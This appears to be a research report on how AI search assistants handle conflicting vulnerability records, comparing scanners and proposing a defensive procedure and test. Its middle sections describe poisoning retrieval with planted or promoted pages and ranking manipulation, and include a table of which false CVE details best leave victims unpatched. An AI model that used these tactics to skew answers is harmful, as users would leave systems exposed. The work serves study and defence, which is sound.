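Planted texts can also push genuine ones out of search results. For *AuthRank*, Jia, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) collected about 300 excerpts from threat reports and news about hacking groups, and wrote ten false passages for each of five questions. For one question, about the purpose of the group Scattered Spider, the search returned only false passages. In a separate case, a single invented blog post described a malicious web address as harmless, and the system repeated this. No genuine document mentioned the address, and a new flaw may likewise have no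 independent page describing it yet. The researchers call these cases illustrative because there are so few.

### What happens in real AI search

The best evidence that outsiders can meet the retrieval condition comes from advertising. Some companies sell "generative engine optimisation" (GEO), the practice of getting a client's name into AI answers. *GEOHunter* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traced one such operation through 1,985 accounts on three Chinese publishing platforms and attributed 466,357 promotional articles to it.

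They then put shopping questions to nine assistants, including ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. Accounts in the network had written 4.5% of the cited pages that the researchers could retrieve. Including apparent copies on other sites raises the share to 7.2%, and including every page that names the client raises it to 20%, though some of those pages are probably independent coverage. In a second set of questions, 52% of answers named the network's client and 68% named a leading brand in the same category.

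Tang and colleagues found no relation between how much the network published about a client and how often the assistants named it. Being named on a cited page seemed to matter more. When at least one cited page named the client, 59% of answers did too, compared with 15% otherwise. This is a correlation, and some clients would have appeared without the campaign. A Chinese television investigation in March 2026 gave a clearer demonstration, in which a GEO service had major assistants recommending a nonexistent product within days.

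Most of the assistants found the network's articles through copies on other websites, which is relevant here because vulnerability databases copy one another automatically. But a shopping question has no official answer and attracts many promotional pages, whereas a question about a CVE has a few recognised databases that a search engine may rank first.

Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested the generation condition separately in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*. They replaced one or more of the top search results with pages that recommended a particular brand, then asked 13 models 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. The attack succeeded in none of the cases with Claude Sonnet 4.6, in 0.8% with GPT-5.4-mini and in 31.4% with Gemini 3 Flash.

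Attacks using one page with false credentials succeeded 14% of the time on average. The success rate was 25% with three pages that seemed to agree independently and 37% with three that cited one another. It rose with the number of different sources, but not when one source appeared repeatedly. A page's position in the results made little difference.

Exact copies look less worrying in this result than in Schuster and colleagues' tests, where repeating one user's table changed models' preferences. The result is less reassuring for vulnerability records, because the same wrong range can appear under three well-known names, in the NVD, an unreviewed GitHub advisory and a converted OSV entry. A model may count these as three sources even though one analyst wrote the range, so the attacker may not need to create a false consensus.

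Models with low rates may still be vulnerable on this kind of question. Chen, Ren and colleagues also tested recommendations for "skills", add-on packages for AI agents. When several pages supported invented skills, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 accepted them in 17 of 18 cases, although GPT-5.4-mini had resisted nearly every brand promotion. A model that rejects advertising may more readily accept text that looks like technical documentation, and there is even less reason to reject a genuine advisory.

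Crude methods of promotion may fail. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation (2026)* cites research in which AI search engines' ranking removed traditional search spam, but content aimed at the answering model still worked. It also cites attacks that biased Bing Copilot and Perplexity. *Adversarial Hubness Detector (2026)* describes a demonstration by the security company Zenity Labs in which one document made Microsoft 365 Copilot give false answers. Researchers made the content for these demonstrations, so the results support the general threat more than they support an attack that uses genuine records.

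### Which conflicts help an attacker

| Promoted value | Likely effect | Value to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed version that still has the flaw | The user updates, then stops looking | High |
| An affected range that omits vulnerable releases | The user does nothing | High |
| A lower severity band | The user patches later | Moderate, and only until the patch |
| A higher severity band | Staff rush to fix a minor flaw | Low, unless it delays more urgent work |
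| A range that includes safe releases | Staff investigate a false alarm | Low |

The most useful false detail for an attacker may be a fixed version number that is too low. An administrator who updates to that version is still vulnerable, but a scanner that reads the same record will stop reporting the flaw, so nothing prompts a second look. If the affected range is too narrow instead, an administrator may still update for another reason and remove the flaw by accident.

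How much an attacker gains from a lower severity score depends on the organisation's patching rules. A company that patches Medium flaws later than High ones would leave CVE-2026-40898 open for longer if its assistant reported only GitHub's Medium score instead of NIST's High one. This would help an attacker even if the Medium score were correct. But if both scores fall in the same band, as they do for the runC flaw, getting the assistant to report the lower one probably changes nothing.

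An inflated score, such as CISA's 9.1 for the 2024 curl flaw, mostly wastes time. An attacker could use several to distract a small team from a more serious flaw, but this is speculative, and nobody seems to have documented it.

### How often does a usable conflict exist?

For severity, a rough estimate is possible. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, at least 61% of CVEs with two scores had different ones, but a difference is useful to the attacker only if it changes the band. In NIST's audit of GitHub on 23 June 2026, 36 of 40 CVEs had different vectors, and 23 of those fell in different bands. This gives two estimates of how often the bands differ when a CVE has two scores:

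- from the audit alone, 23 / 40 = 58%
- from the larger comparison, 0.61 × 23 / 36 = 39%

Many CVEs don't have two scores. Sonatype found that 64% of open-source CVEs from 2025 had no NVD score. If 39% to 58% of the remaining 36% have one score in a lower band than the other, that is between 14% (0.36 × 0.39) and 21% (0.36 × 0.58) of all open-source CVEs.

The estimate assumes that every CVE with an NVD score also has a separate CNA score, which makes it too high. It also assumes that GitHub's 40 CVEs are typical, but they may not be. The share has probably fallen since April 2026, when NIST stopped routinely adding a second score. Scores from Linux distributors and CISA would raise it again.

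The version data give only an upper limit on how often an attacker could change the answer by promoting a wrong record. Kim and colleagues checked C and C++ flaws and found that at least 24% of the NVD's version ranges ended too early. But if every record repeats the mistake, the assistant will be wrong without an attacker's help. Promoting a wrong record changes the answer only if a correct record exists and would otherwise have decided it.

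Nobody seems to have counted how often a correct vendor advisory exists alongside an NVD range that ends too early. If one exists for between a tenth and half of those flaws, 2.4% to 12% of the CVEs have a usable conflict. These percentages apply only to C and C++ projects with public patches, and many of the flaws will be hard to exploit or in software that few people use.

Even a low rate of usable conflicts may be enough for an attacker, who can choose the target. More than 100,000 CVEs appeared in 2026 by mid-November. If 1% of them had a usable conflict, an attacker would have about 1,000 to choose from. But the risk that an ordinary user asking about an ordinary CVE will get an answer based on a record an attacker has promoted is probably very small, and the assistant is much more likely to be wrong because of an honest error.

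### Where the attack fails

When an assistant looks up a CVE ID in a single database, an attacker can't influence the answer by promoting a divergent record, because the lookup doesn't rank competing sources. For example, the system in *LLM-Assisted Proactive Threat Intelligence for Automated Reasoning (2025)* takes its CVE data from an NVD feed, and publishing more web pages won't change the record in that feed. If the NVD record is wrong, the user still gets a wrong answer, but not because an attacker promoted it.

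Ranking matters in a system such as *CyberRAG (2025)*, which searches vulnerability databases, technical documentation and incident reports by similarity. Its developers chose the sources, so an attacker would normally have to get text into one of them first. Assistants that search the live web are the most exposed because anyone can publish there.

Correct copies also make the attack harder. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues added more texts with the correct answer, the success rate of a single PoisonedRAG text dropped from 69% to 14%. CorruptRAG's rate fell only to about 80%, but its texts contain arguments against the correct answer, which a genuine record doesn't. Hundreds of pages describe a flaw as famous as Log4Shell, and the model probably learned the fix in training, so a promoted record is unlikely to outweigh both.

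However, copies protect users only if they contain the right value. For a little-known library, most of the pages may be automatic copies of the NVD or CNA record. If that record is wrong and the vendor's advisory is right, the copies help the attacker.

Timing also limits the attack. An assistant has the fewest sources to compare in the first days after disclosure, but the attacker needs some of that time to find a useful error, publish pages and wait for search engines to index them. The publisher may correct the record in the meantime. The attack could still work after a correction, because copies can keep the old value for months, as GitHub's copy did for the 2024 curl flaw.

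Finally, the attack works only if the assistant's answer affects what someone does. Organisations often patch according to scanner reports or a vendor's update schedule, neither of which depends on a chat assistant, and automatic updates remove the flaw whatever the assistant answers. The attack is more plausible when someone asks an assistant whether a scanner's alert is real, or when an AI agent sorts the alerts. None of the studies here measured whether a wrong answer delayed a patch.

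### Why filters may let a genuine record through

Most filters look for signs that someone wrote a document to deceive the model. When Zhang, Chen and colleagues asked a language model to detect planted texts, it caught 95% of those that gave the model direct orders, but only 10% of CorruptRAG's, which simply make false statements. It flagged clean texts more often than CorruptRAG's, at 20%. *GEO-Bench (2026)*, which compares 15 methods of ranking manipulation, also found that effective manipulation is detectable but hard to filter out.

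A genuine record should be even harder to catch. It contains no instructions to the model, it reads like any other advisory, and a fact-checker who looks up the CVE will find the same value in a real database. A filter that compares documents with the NVD would approve a wrong NVD range and might reject the vendor's correct one.

Filters based on the source's reputation could make the same mistake. Jia and colleagues score each document by how much other documents support it and favor those with high scores. This improved accuracy against planted texts by about 10 to 15% in most of their tests on general questions. But they acknowledge that a new report from an author unknown to the system gets a low score. A small vendor's first advisory is such a report, while the NVD's entry may have several copies supporting it.

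The promotion itself may leave traces. Tang and colleagues identified their network by its accounts' behavior, such as publishing copied titles or writing about the same client within a day of one another. This method would be difficult to apply to vulnerability records, because legitimate databases also publish nearly identical pages about the same CVE within hours.

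## How should a tool choose among conflicting records?

A tool should work out which copy of the software the user has, then apply a separate rule to each field instead of trusting one database for everything. Vulnerability scanners already do part of this by choosing records with fixed rules, so search rankings don't affect their choices. But the rules vary between scanners, and two scanners often report different flaws in the same software.

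### The rules that scanners use

Trivy, an open-source scanner, chooses which advisories to use based on how the software was installed. According to Trivy's *Vulnerability Scanning*, it checks a Python package installed with Amazon Linux's package manager only against Amazon's advisories, and one installed with pip, Python's own installer, against the GitHub and GitLab databases. A distributor may have backported a fix to an older version, so the upstream fixed version would be the wrong comparison for its package.

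Trivy takes the severity from the same source. The NVD rates CVE-2023-0464 High and Red Hat rates it Low, so Trivy shows Low for Red Hat's package. If the chosen source has neither a severity label nor a CVSS score, Trivy uses the NVD's rating, or another vendor's if the NVD has none yet. Its detailed output includes the source it used and the other ratings.

Grype, a scanner from Anchore, keeps the databases separate. Anchore's *Vulnerability Scanning* explains that Grype uses distributors' data for Linux packages, GitHub's advisories for language packages such as npm's, and the NVD for most other software. Each finding keeps the ID from its original database. An option converts these to CVE IDs, but it also replaces the advisory's other details with those of the CVE record, so the reported severity may change.

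Matches based on the NVD's product names (CPE names) are the least reliable. For example, the Python library `docker` can match flaws in the Docker container software because the two have similar CPE names.

OSV-Scanner, the official scanner for OSV.dev, groups records by alias. OSV-Scanner's *Output* describes a Go package with one entry from GitHub and another from the Go database. Both list CVE-2021-3121 as an alias, so the scanner reports one flaw. For Linux packages, it also follows "upstream" links. According to OSV.dev, the scanner shows the distributor's notice and hides the CVE records grouped under it. This suits backports, but a reader of the report won't see that the hidden record gives a different version.

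Grouping works only if the links are right. The documentation for Dependency-Track, a tool for monitoring software components, warns that some OSV aliases connect flaws that are related but not the same. If one record wrongly lists two CVE IDs as aliases, a program that follows the links will treat two flaws as one. Records of the same flaw can also be left ungrouped. In OSV's *Always return the upstream aliases when no alias groups are generated*, a maintainer explains that OSV.dev skipped the grouping for one flaw because it found too many linked records.

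OPSWAT's *How Does OESIS Prioritize the Source of Truth for CVE Reporting?* says the security company's OESIS software uses the vendor's advisory first, then the NVD, then other sources. Docker's *Advisory database sources and matching service* and Snyk's *Severity levels of detected Linux vulnerabilities* describe similar preferences for severity ratings. GitLab's *Spike*, a planning note, instead calls for container scanning to use the NVD's score, even though the Trivy database it draws on also has the vendor's. Under that plan, GitLab would show CVE-2023-0464 as High, while Trivy shows it as Low.

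### How much the results differ

*Static Analysis Tool Discrepancies and the Pursuit of a Unified Vulnerability Database* (Boles, 2025) compares the results of running Trivy and Grype on 927 Docker images. Grype reported 603,259 vulnerabilities and Trivy 473,661. The two tools reported the same number for only 142 images. Neither tool found any vulnerabilities in 62 of those, and for the other 80 their lists of vulnerability IDs always differed.

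Even when both tools reported the same ID, they disagreed on its severity 60,799 times. For example, Grype rated CVE-2019-8457 "negligible" and Trivy rated it Critical. Trivy drew on nine more databases than Grype but found fewer flaws. Boles attributes the differences mainly to how each tool combines its records. The tools and data date from 2023 and early 2024, so current numbers may differ.

A newer and much larger comparison found even less agreement. Kapelinski, Machado and Kreutz (2026), in *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images*, ran Trivy, Grype and OSV-Scanner on 52,895 images. They counted each combination of vulnerability and package once per image. Only 2.7% of these combinations were reported by all three scanners, and 66.8% were reported by only one.

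That probably overstates the disagreement. Trivy failed on a fifth of the images, mostly because parallel runs competed for its cache, but this can't explain most of the gap because Trivy scanned the other four-fifths. A bigger problem may be that the study doesn't describe merging aliases. If one scanner reports a GHSA number and another reports the matching CVE ID, the same flaw would be counted twice.

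Differences in naming don't fully explain why scanners disagree, however. *Vexed by VEX tools* (2025) compared seven container scanners and found the closest match between Trivy and Grype, with a Jaccard index of 0.69. Limiting the comparison to flaws with CVE IDs raised the highest index only to 0.76. Running two scanners, as Kapelinski and colleagues recommend, finds more flaws but doesn't show which scanner is right when they disagree.

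### Where each simple rule fails

| Rule | Reason to use it | A case where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor first | The vendor has the code | Oracle's advisory for CVE-2024-54534 names only Java 8u441, though earlier releases may well have the flaw |
| NVD first | One publisher covers almost every product | The NVD's range for CVE-2026-8926 includes curl 8.14.2, which has the patch |
| Highest severity | It errs on the side of caution | CISA's withdrawn 9.1 for the 2024 curl flaw beats its corrected 3.4 |
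| Newest record | It should pick up corrections | GitHub's advisory for that flaw still had the 9.1 after a later update |
| Majority vote | Several sources seem safer than one | Three copies of a wrong range outvote a correct vendor advisory |

The Oracle case is partly a problem of interpretation. Oracle's updates are cumulative, so some scanners assume that every release up to 8u441 has the flaw. OPSWAT flags only 8u441, to avoid false alarms about releases that Oracle hasn't confirmed are affected. For someone running an older release, "unknown" would be more accurate than "not affected".

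The same rule worked better for two flaws in Microsoft's 3D Viewer because Microsoft stated where the affected range begins, and Oracle didn't. Microsoft's range starts at version 7.0.0, so OPSWAT excluded version 6.1908, while some other scanners flagged every version. A tool can follow what a vendor explicitly states without drawing conclusions from what the vendor omits.

Choosing the most recently modified record is unreliable because OSV.dev updates a record's modification date whenever its aliases change, even if nobody has looked at the severity or the affected versions.

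Choosing the highest severity also doesn't help when records disagree about which versions are affected. It gives the least careful scorer the most influence, because one inflated score can decide the result.

### Why a vote misleads when records are copies

Trivy's documentation includes a sample list of seven severity ratings for one flaw. The NVD, GitHub and two Linux distributors rate it Critical, while Amazon, Red Hat and Ubuntu rate it Medium. A majority vote would choose Critical, 4 to 3. But if GitHub and one of the distributors had copied the NVD's rating, only two separate judgements would support Critical, and Medium would win 3 to 2.

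To see how much copying matters, suppose there are two possible answers and each analyst independently picks the right one 70% of the time.

- With three independent records, the majority is right 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4% of the time.
- With five independent records, it is right 83.7% of the time.
- With five records, three of them copies of one analyst's answer, it is right 70% of the time.

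In the last case, the three copies always outvote the other two analysts. Adding two copies to three independent records has lowered the vote's accuracy from 78.4% to 70%.

A majority vote can be much less accurate for version ranges. Kim and colleagues found that the NVD's range was exactly right for only about 29% of the C and C++ flaws they checked. If three of five records repeat the NVD's range, the vote will also be right only about 29% of the time, even if the other two are always correct.

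Counting each original author once would keep copies from inflating the count, but a tool first has to identify who wrote each value. Some copies are easy to spot, such as GitHub's unreviewed advisories and the records that OSV.dev converts from the CVE List, but others aren't.

### A procedure for an assistant

The safest approach is to have the language model interpret the question and write the answer, while ordinary code collects and compares the records. The procedure has six steps.

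1. Fetch the records by CVE ID from a fixed list of sources: the CVE List, the NVD, GitHub, OSV.dev, the project and the relevant distributor. Follow both aliases and "upstream" links, and check that each linked record really concerns the same flaw.
2. For every field, save the value, its original author and its date. Where a record has only one date, saved copies from different days can show when a value changed.
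3. Compare the fields in code, using the package manager's own rules for version numbers. Sorted as text, 2.9 comes after 2.31, although it is the older release.
4. Find out which package the user has, who built it and the full build number.
5. Apply a rule to each field. Take the fixed version from whoever built the installed copy, and start with the project's current advisory for the affected range of an upstream release. For severity, keep every independent score.
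6. Work out what the user should do according to each record that applies. If the action is the same every time, give one answer. If it isn't, show the conflict and name the publishers.

The sixth step keeps the assistant from overwhelming users with disagreements that are unlikely to change what they do. The runC scores, for example, differ but are all High, so they would usually lead to the same action. But a company that patches High flaws within a week and Low ones within six months needs to see both ratings for CVE-2023-0464, with a note that Red Hat's rating applies to Red Hat's own build.

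A tool should also distinguish "not affected" from "no record found". Trivy's method can miss a flaw if the distributor's advisory is late. For systems that are no longer supported, this problem is permanent. Anchore warns that scans of Ubuntu 18.04 won't show flaws that Ubuntu's security team published after support ended in May 2023. If an assistant finds no advisory for such a system, it should say it doesn't know whether the system is affected.

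### The procedure applied to one version

Suppose a user asks, "I have version 2.20.0 of the Python library requests. Am I affected by CVE-2023-32681?" Trivy's documentation uses this flaw to explain backports. The upstream project fixed it in 2.31.0, and Red Hat copied the fix into its own build, 2.20.0-3.

In the first step, the assistant fetches the CVE and NVD entries, GitHub's advisory and Red Hat's notice, RHSA-2023:4520. It needs to follow "upstream" links as well as aliases to find the Red Hat notice. The code then finds two fixed versions, 2.31.0 and 2.20.0-3, and records that they belong to different packages.

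The user's "2.20.0" isn't enough to tell which one applies. On a Red Hat system, the library's information file also gives only 2.20.0, without the build number. The assistant has to query the package manager or ask the user to do so.

| Installed copy | Fixed version that applies | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2.20.0 from pip | 2.31.0 | Affected, and needs an upstream release with the fix |
| Red Hat's build 2.20.0-2 | 2.20.0-3 | Affected, and needs Red Hat's update |
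| Red Hat's build 2.20.0-3 | 2.20.0-3 | Not affected |

A tool that compared everything with 2.31.0 would flag all three copies, including the patched one. Once the assistant identifies which copy is installed, the two records no longer conflict, and it can give one answer and cite its source. If it can't identify the copy, it should give both fixed versions and explain which package each belongs to.

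The table covers only this flaw. Before recommending a release, the assistant should run the same check for the library's other CVEs, since the first version without one flaw may contain another.

### What an attacker could still do

Fetching records by CVE ID from a fixed list of sources removes most of the attacker's influence over ranking, just as a lookup in a single database does. Tracing each value to its author prevents copies from counting as extra evidence. If the tool compares the values in code, the order of the records and the persuasiveness of their wording don't affect its choice.

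Some routes remain open:

- The original record may be wrong, or an attacker may persuade a database to accept a bad edit.
- A false alias can attach the wrong record to a flaw or merge two flaws.
- A source may be unavailable, leaving only the wrong record to compare.
- A user who describes a flaw without its CVE ID still needs a search to find the ID, and an attacker could influence that search.

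Small vendors are the hardest case. Thompson and colleagues found that most publish advisories only as web pages or PDFs. A model would have to find and read these, which could again expose it to ranking manipulation. The assistant can reduce the risk by starting from the vendor's known website and having the model extract only the versions and dates. A signed, machine-readable advisory would help confirm who published the data, though not whether the data are right.

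### Do conflict-aware retrieval methods help?

Researchers have also built general methods for handling retrieved documents that disagree. These methods don't need a list of trusted databases, so they could help with web pages and PDFs. Two 2026 papers on such methods report clear gains on general questions.

*ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) checks retrieved documents for conflicts by comparing them in pairs. Five documents make ten pairs, and asking a language model about each pair is expensive, so a small classifier handles 73% of the pairs and only the uncertain ones go to the language model. This cut the cost of detection from $0.068 to $0.026 per question, but accuracy fell from 95.1% to 90.8%.

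The system then sorts each conflict by type. For factual conflicts, it scores the sources on authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency. For changes over time, it favours the latest source. For differences of opinion, it presents all sides.

*EvidentialRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) uses a small model to estimate how strongly each document supports each possible answer. It combines these estimates and tracks how much the documents conflict. It then answers directly, explains the disagreement or declines to answer, depending on how much uncertainty remains.

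| Method and measure | Ordinary retrieval | Best earlier method tested | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConflictRAG: correct answers to ambiguous questions | 46.8% | 60.5% | 65.8% |
| ConflictRAG: correct answers when documents contradict the model's memory | 49.2% | 63.1% | 68.9% |
| EvidentialRAG: answers with an unsupported or contradicted claim | 68.4% | 45.3% | 34.8% |
| EvidentialRAG: conflicts that the answer properly acknowledges | 12.1% | 35.2% | 51.2% |

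EvidentialRAG took 2.1 seconds per question, compared with 1.2 for ordinary retrieval. It also declined to give a definite answer to 39% of the questions in its conflict test, up from 5%. Declining is sensible when the evidence is poor, but over a third of its answers still contained a bad claim.

Both methods have weaknesses that matter for vulnerability records. ConflictRAG's classifier compares embeddings, which often fail to capture differences between numbers, so it might not detect a conflict between two advisories that differ only in a version number. Its source scores give the most weight to authority and recency, which could favour the NVD over a small project, or an outdated record with a new modification date over a correct older one.

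EvidentialRAG can give too much weight to copied records. For each document, it divides a total weight of 1 between the possible answers and an "undecided" share. When it combines two documents, an answer gains support if both support it, or if one supports it and the other is undecided. Where they support different answers, the system assigns 60% of the conflict to "undecided". It then divides all the weight that isn't undecided among the answers in proportion to their support.

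Take an NVD entry and a vendor advisory that disagree, each with 0.6 on its own answer and 0.4 undecided. Working through the formulas with two extra copies of the NVD entry gives these results:

| Order of combination | NVD's answer | Vendor's answer | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVD entry, vendor advisory | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Three NVD copies, vendor advisory | 0.58 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| NVD entry, vendor advisory, two more NVD copies | 0.79 | 0.06 | 0.16 |

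The copies contain no new evidence, but they turn an even split into a clear win for the NVD. By default, the system answers directly when uncertainty is below 0.35, so in the last row it could give the NVD's answer without mentioning the vendor's. Removing the copies before calculating uncertainty would avoid this.

Neither evaluation includes an attacker who tries to exploit the method. Jia and colleagues tested AuthRank, their related method for scoring sources, against planted passages, but not against a genuine record that someone had promoted. For questions with a known CVE ID, the fixed procedure is the better choice because it doesn't rely on guessing from the wording which source to believe.

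### What NIST could change

NIST could make the procedure easier. Poireault reports that NIST, in its 12 August 2026 request for views, described periodic scanning, fixed priorities and manual repair as increasingly inadequate. It wants vulnerability management to become "continuous, contextual, and automated", and asked how to make the NVD easier to automate, more transparent and better at exchanging data with other systems.

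An assistant would benefit most from a modest change to the NVD, which could list an original author, a date and a link to the source record for each value. Software could then recognise copies and withdrawn scores without guessing. Other databases would have to preserve these details when they import a record. Otherwise the second step of the procedure would still depend on matching text and saved copies.

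Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra told Poireault that AI could be suitable for fixing flaws in test environments, but not yet in critical or production systems. That caution is especially sensible when two records recommend different actions and the software has no evidence to decide between them.

### A test that would measure the problem directly

A direct test would give assistants genuine records that disagree and check their answers against the code. It could start with the C and C++ flaws checked by hand in two studies, one by Kim and colleagues and the other by Chen and colleagues. Researchers would collect the NVD, vendor, GitHub and OSV records for each flaw on one date, then keep the flaws for which at least two records give different answers about a real release. The share of flaws kept would show how often such conflicts occur in these sets.

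For each flaw, the questions should cover a vulnerable release and a safe one where possible. Otherwise an assistant that always answers "affected" could get a high score. Backported packages need their own questions, half of which should include the distributor and build number.

The first part of the test would skip retrieval and give the model the records directly. Researchers would vary one thing at a time:

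- the order of the records
- the number of copies of the wrong one, from one to three
- the publishers' names, either genuine or swapped
- whether the model receives both records, only one or none

The condition with no records matters because a model may answer correctly from memory. Testing it on flaws that became public after its training would provide a further check.

The second part would add a search. Researchers would make a private copy of the web pages and databases, to avoid misleading real users, and add pages to it that accurately quote the wrong record. They would then measure how often that record appears in the top k search results and how often the final answer changes. The effect of the attack is the rate of wrong answers with the added pages minus the rate without them.

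A test should put the same questions to an ordinary assistant, one with a conflict-aware method and one that follows the six steps. The results should separate calling a vulnerable release safe from calling a safe release vulnerable, because the first error does more harm. They should also show how often each assistant mentioned the conflict and how often it gave no answer.

Silent failures should be counted separately. Rosso, Brighente and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Solution to Systematically Monitor Inconsistencies in SBOM-based Vulnerability Scanners*, tested seven scanners on 16 software inventories made for the test, with known answers. Several scanners failed on valid inventories without reporting an error, which a user could easily mistake for a clean result. An assistant could make the same mistake when its lookup fails.

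With 400 flaws and one question about each, the margin of error for a single rate would be at most about five percentage points. Testing every combination of two orders, three numbers of copies and two sets of publisher names would require 4,800 answers per model, which is affordable. Checking the versions would cost more. Even experienced annotators don't always agree, so the researchers should also report separate results for flaws that someone has confirmed with a working exploit.
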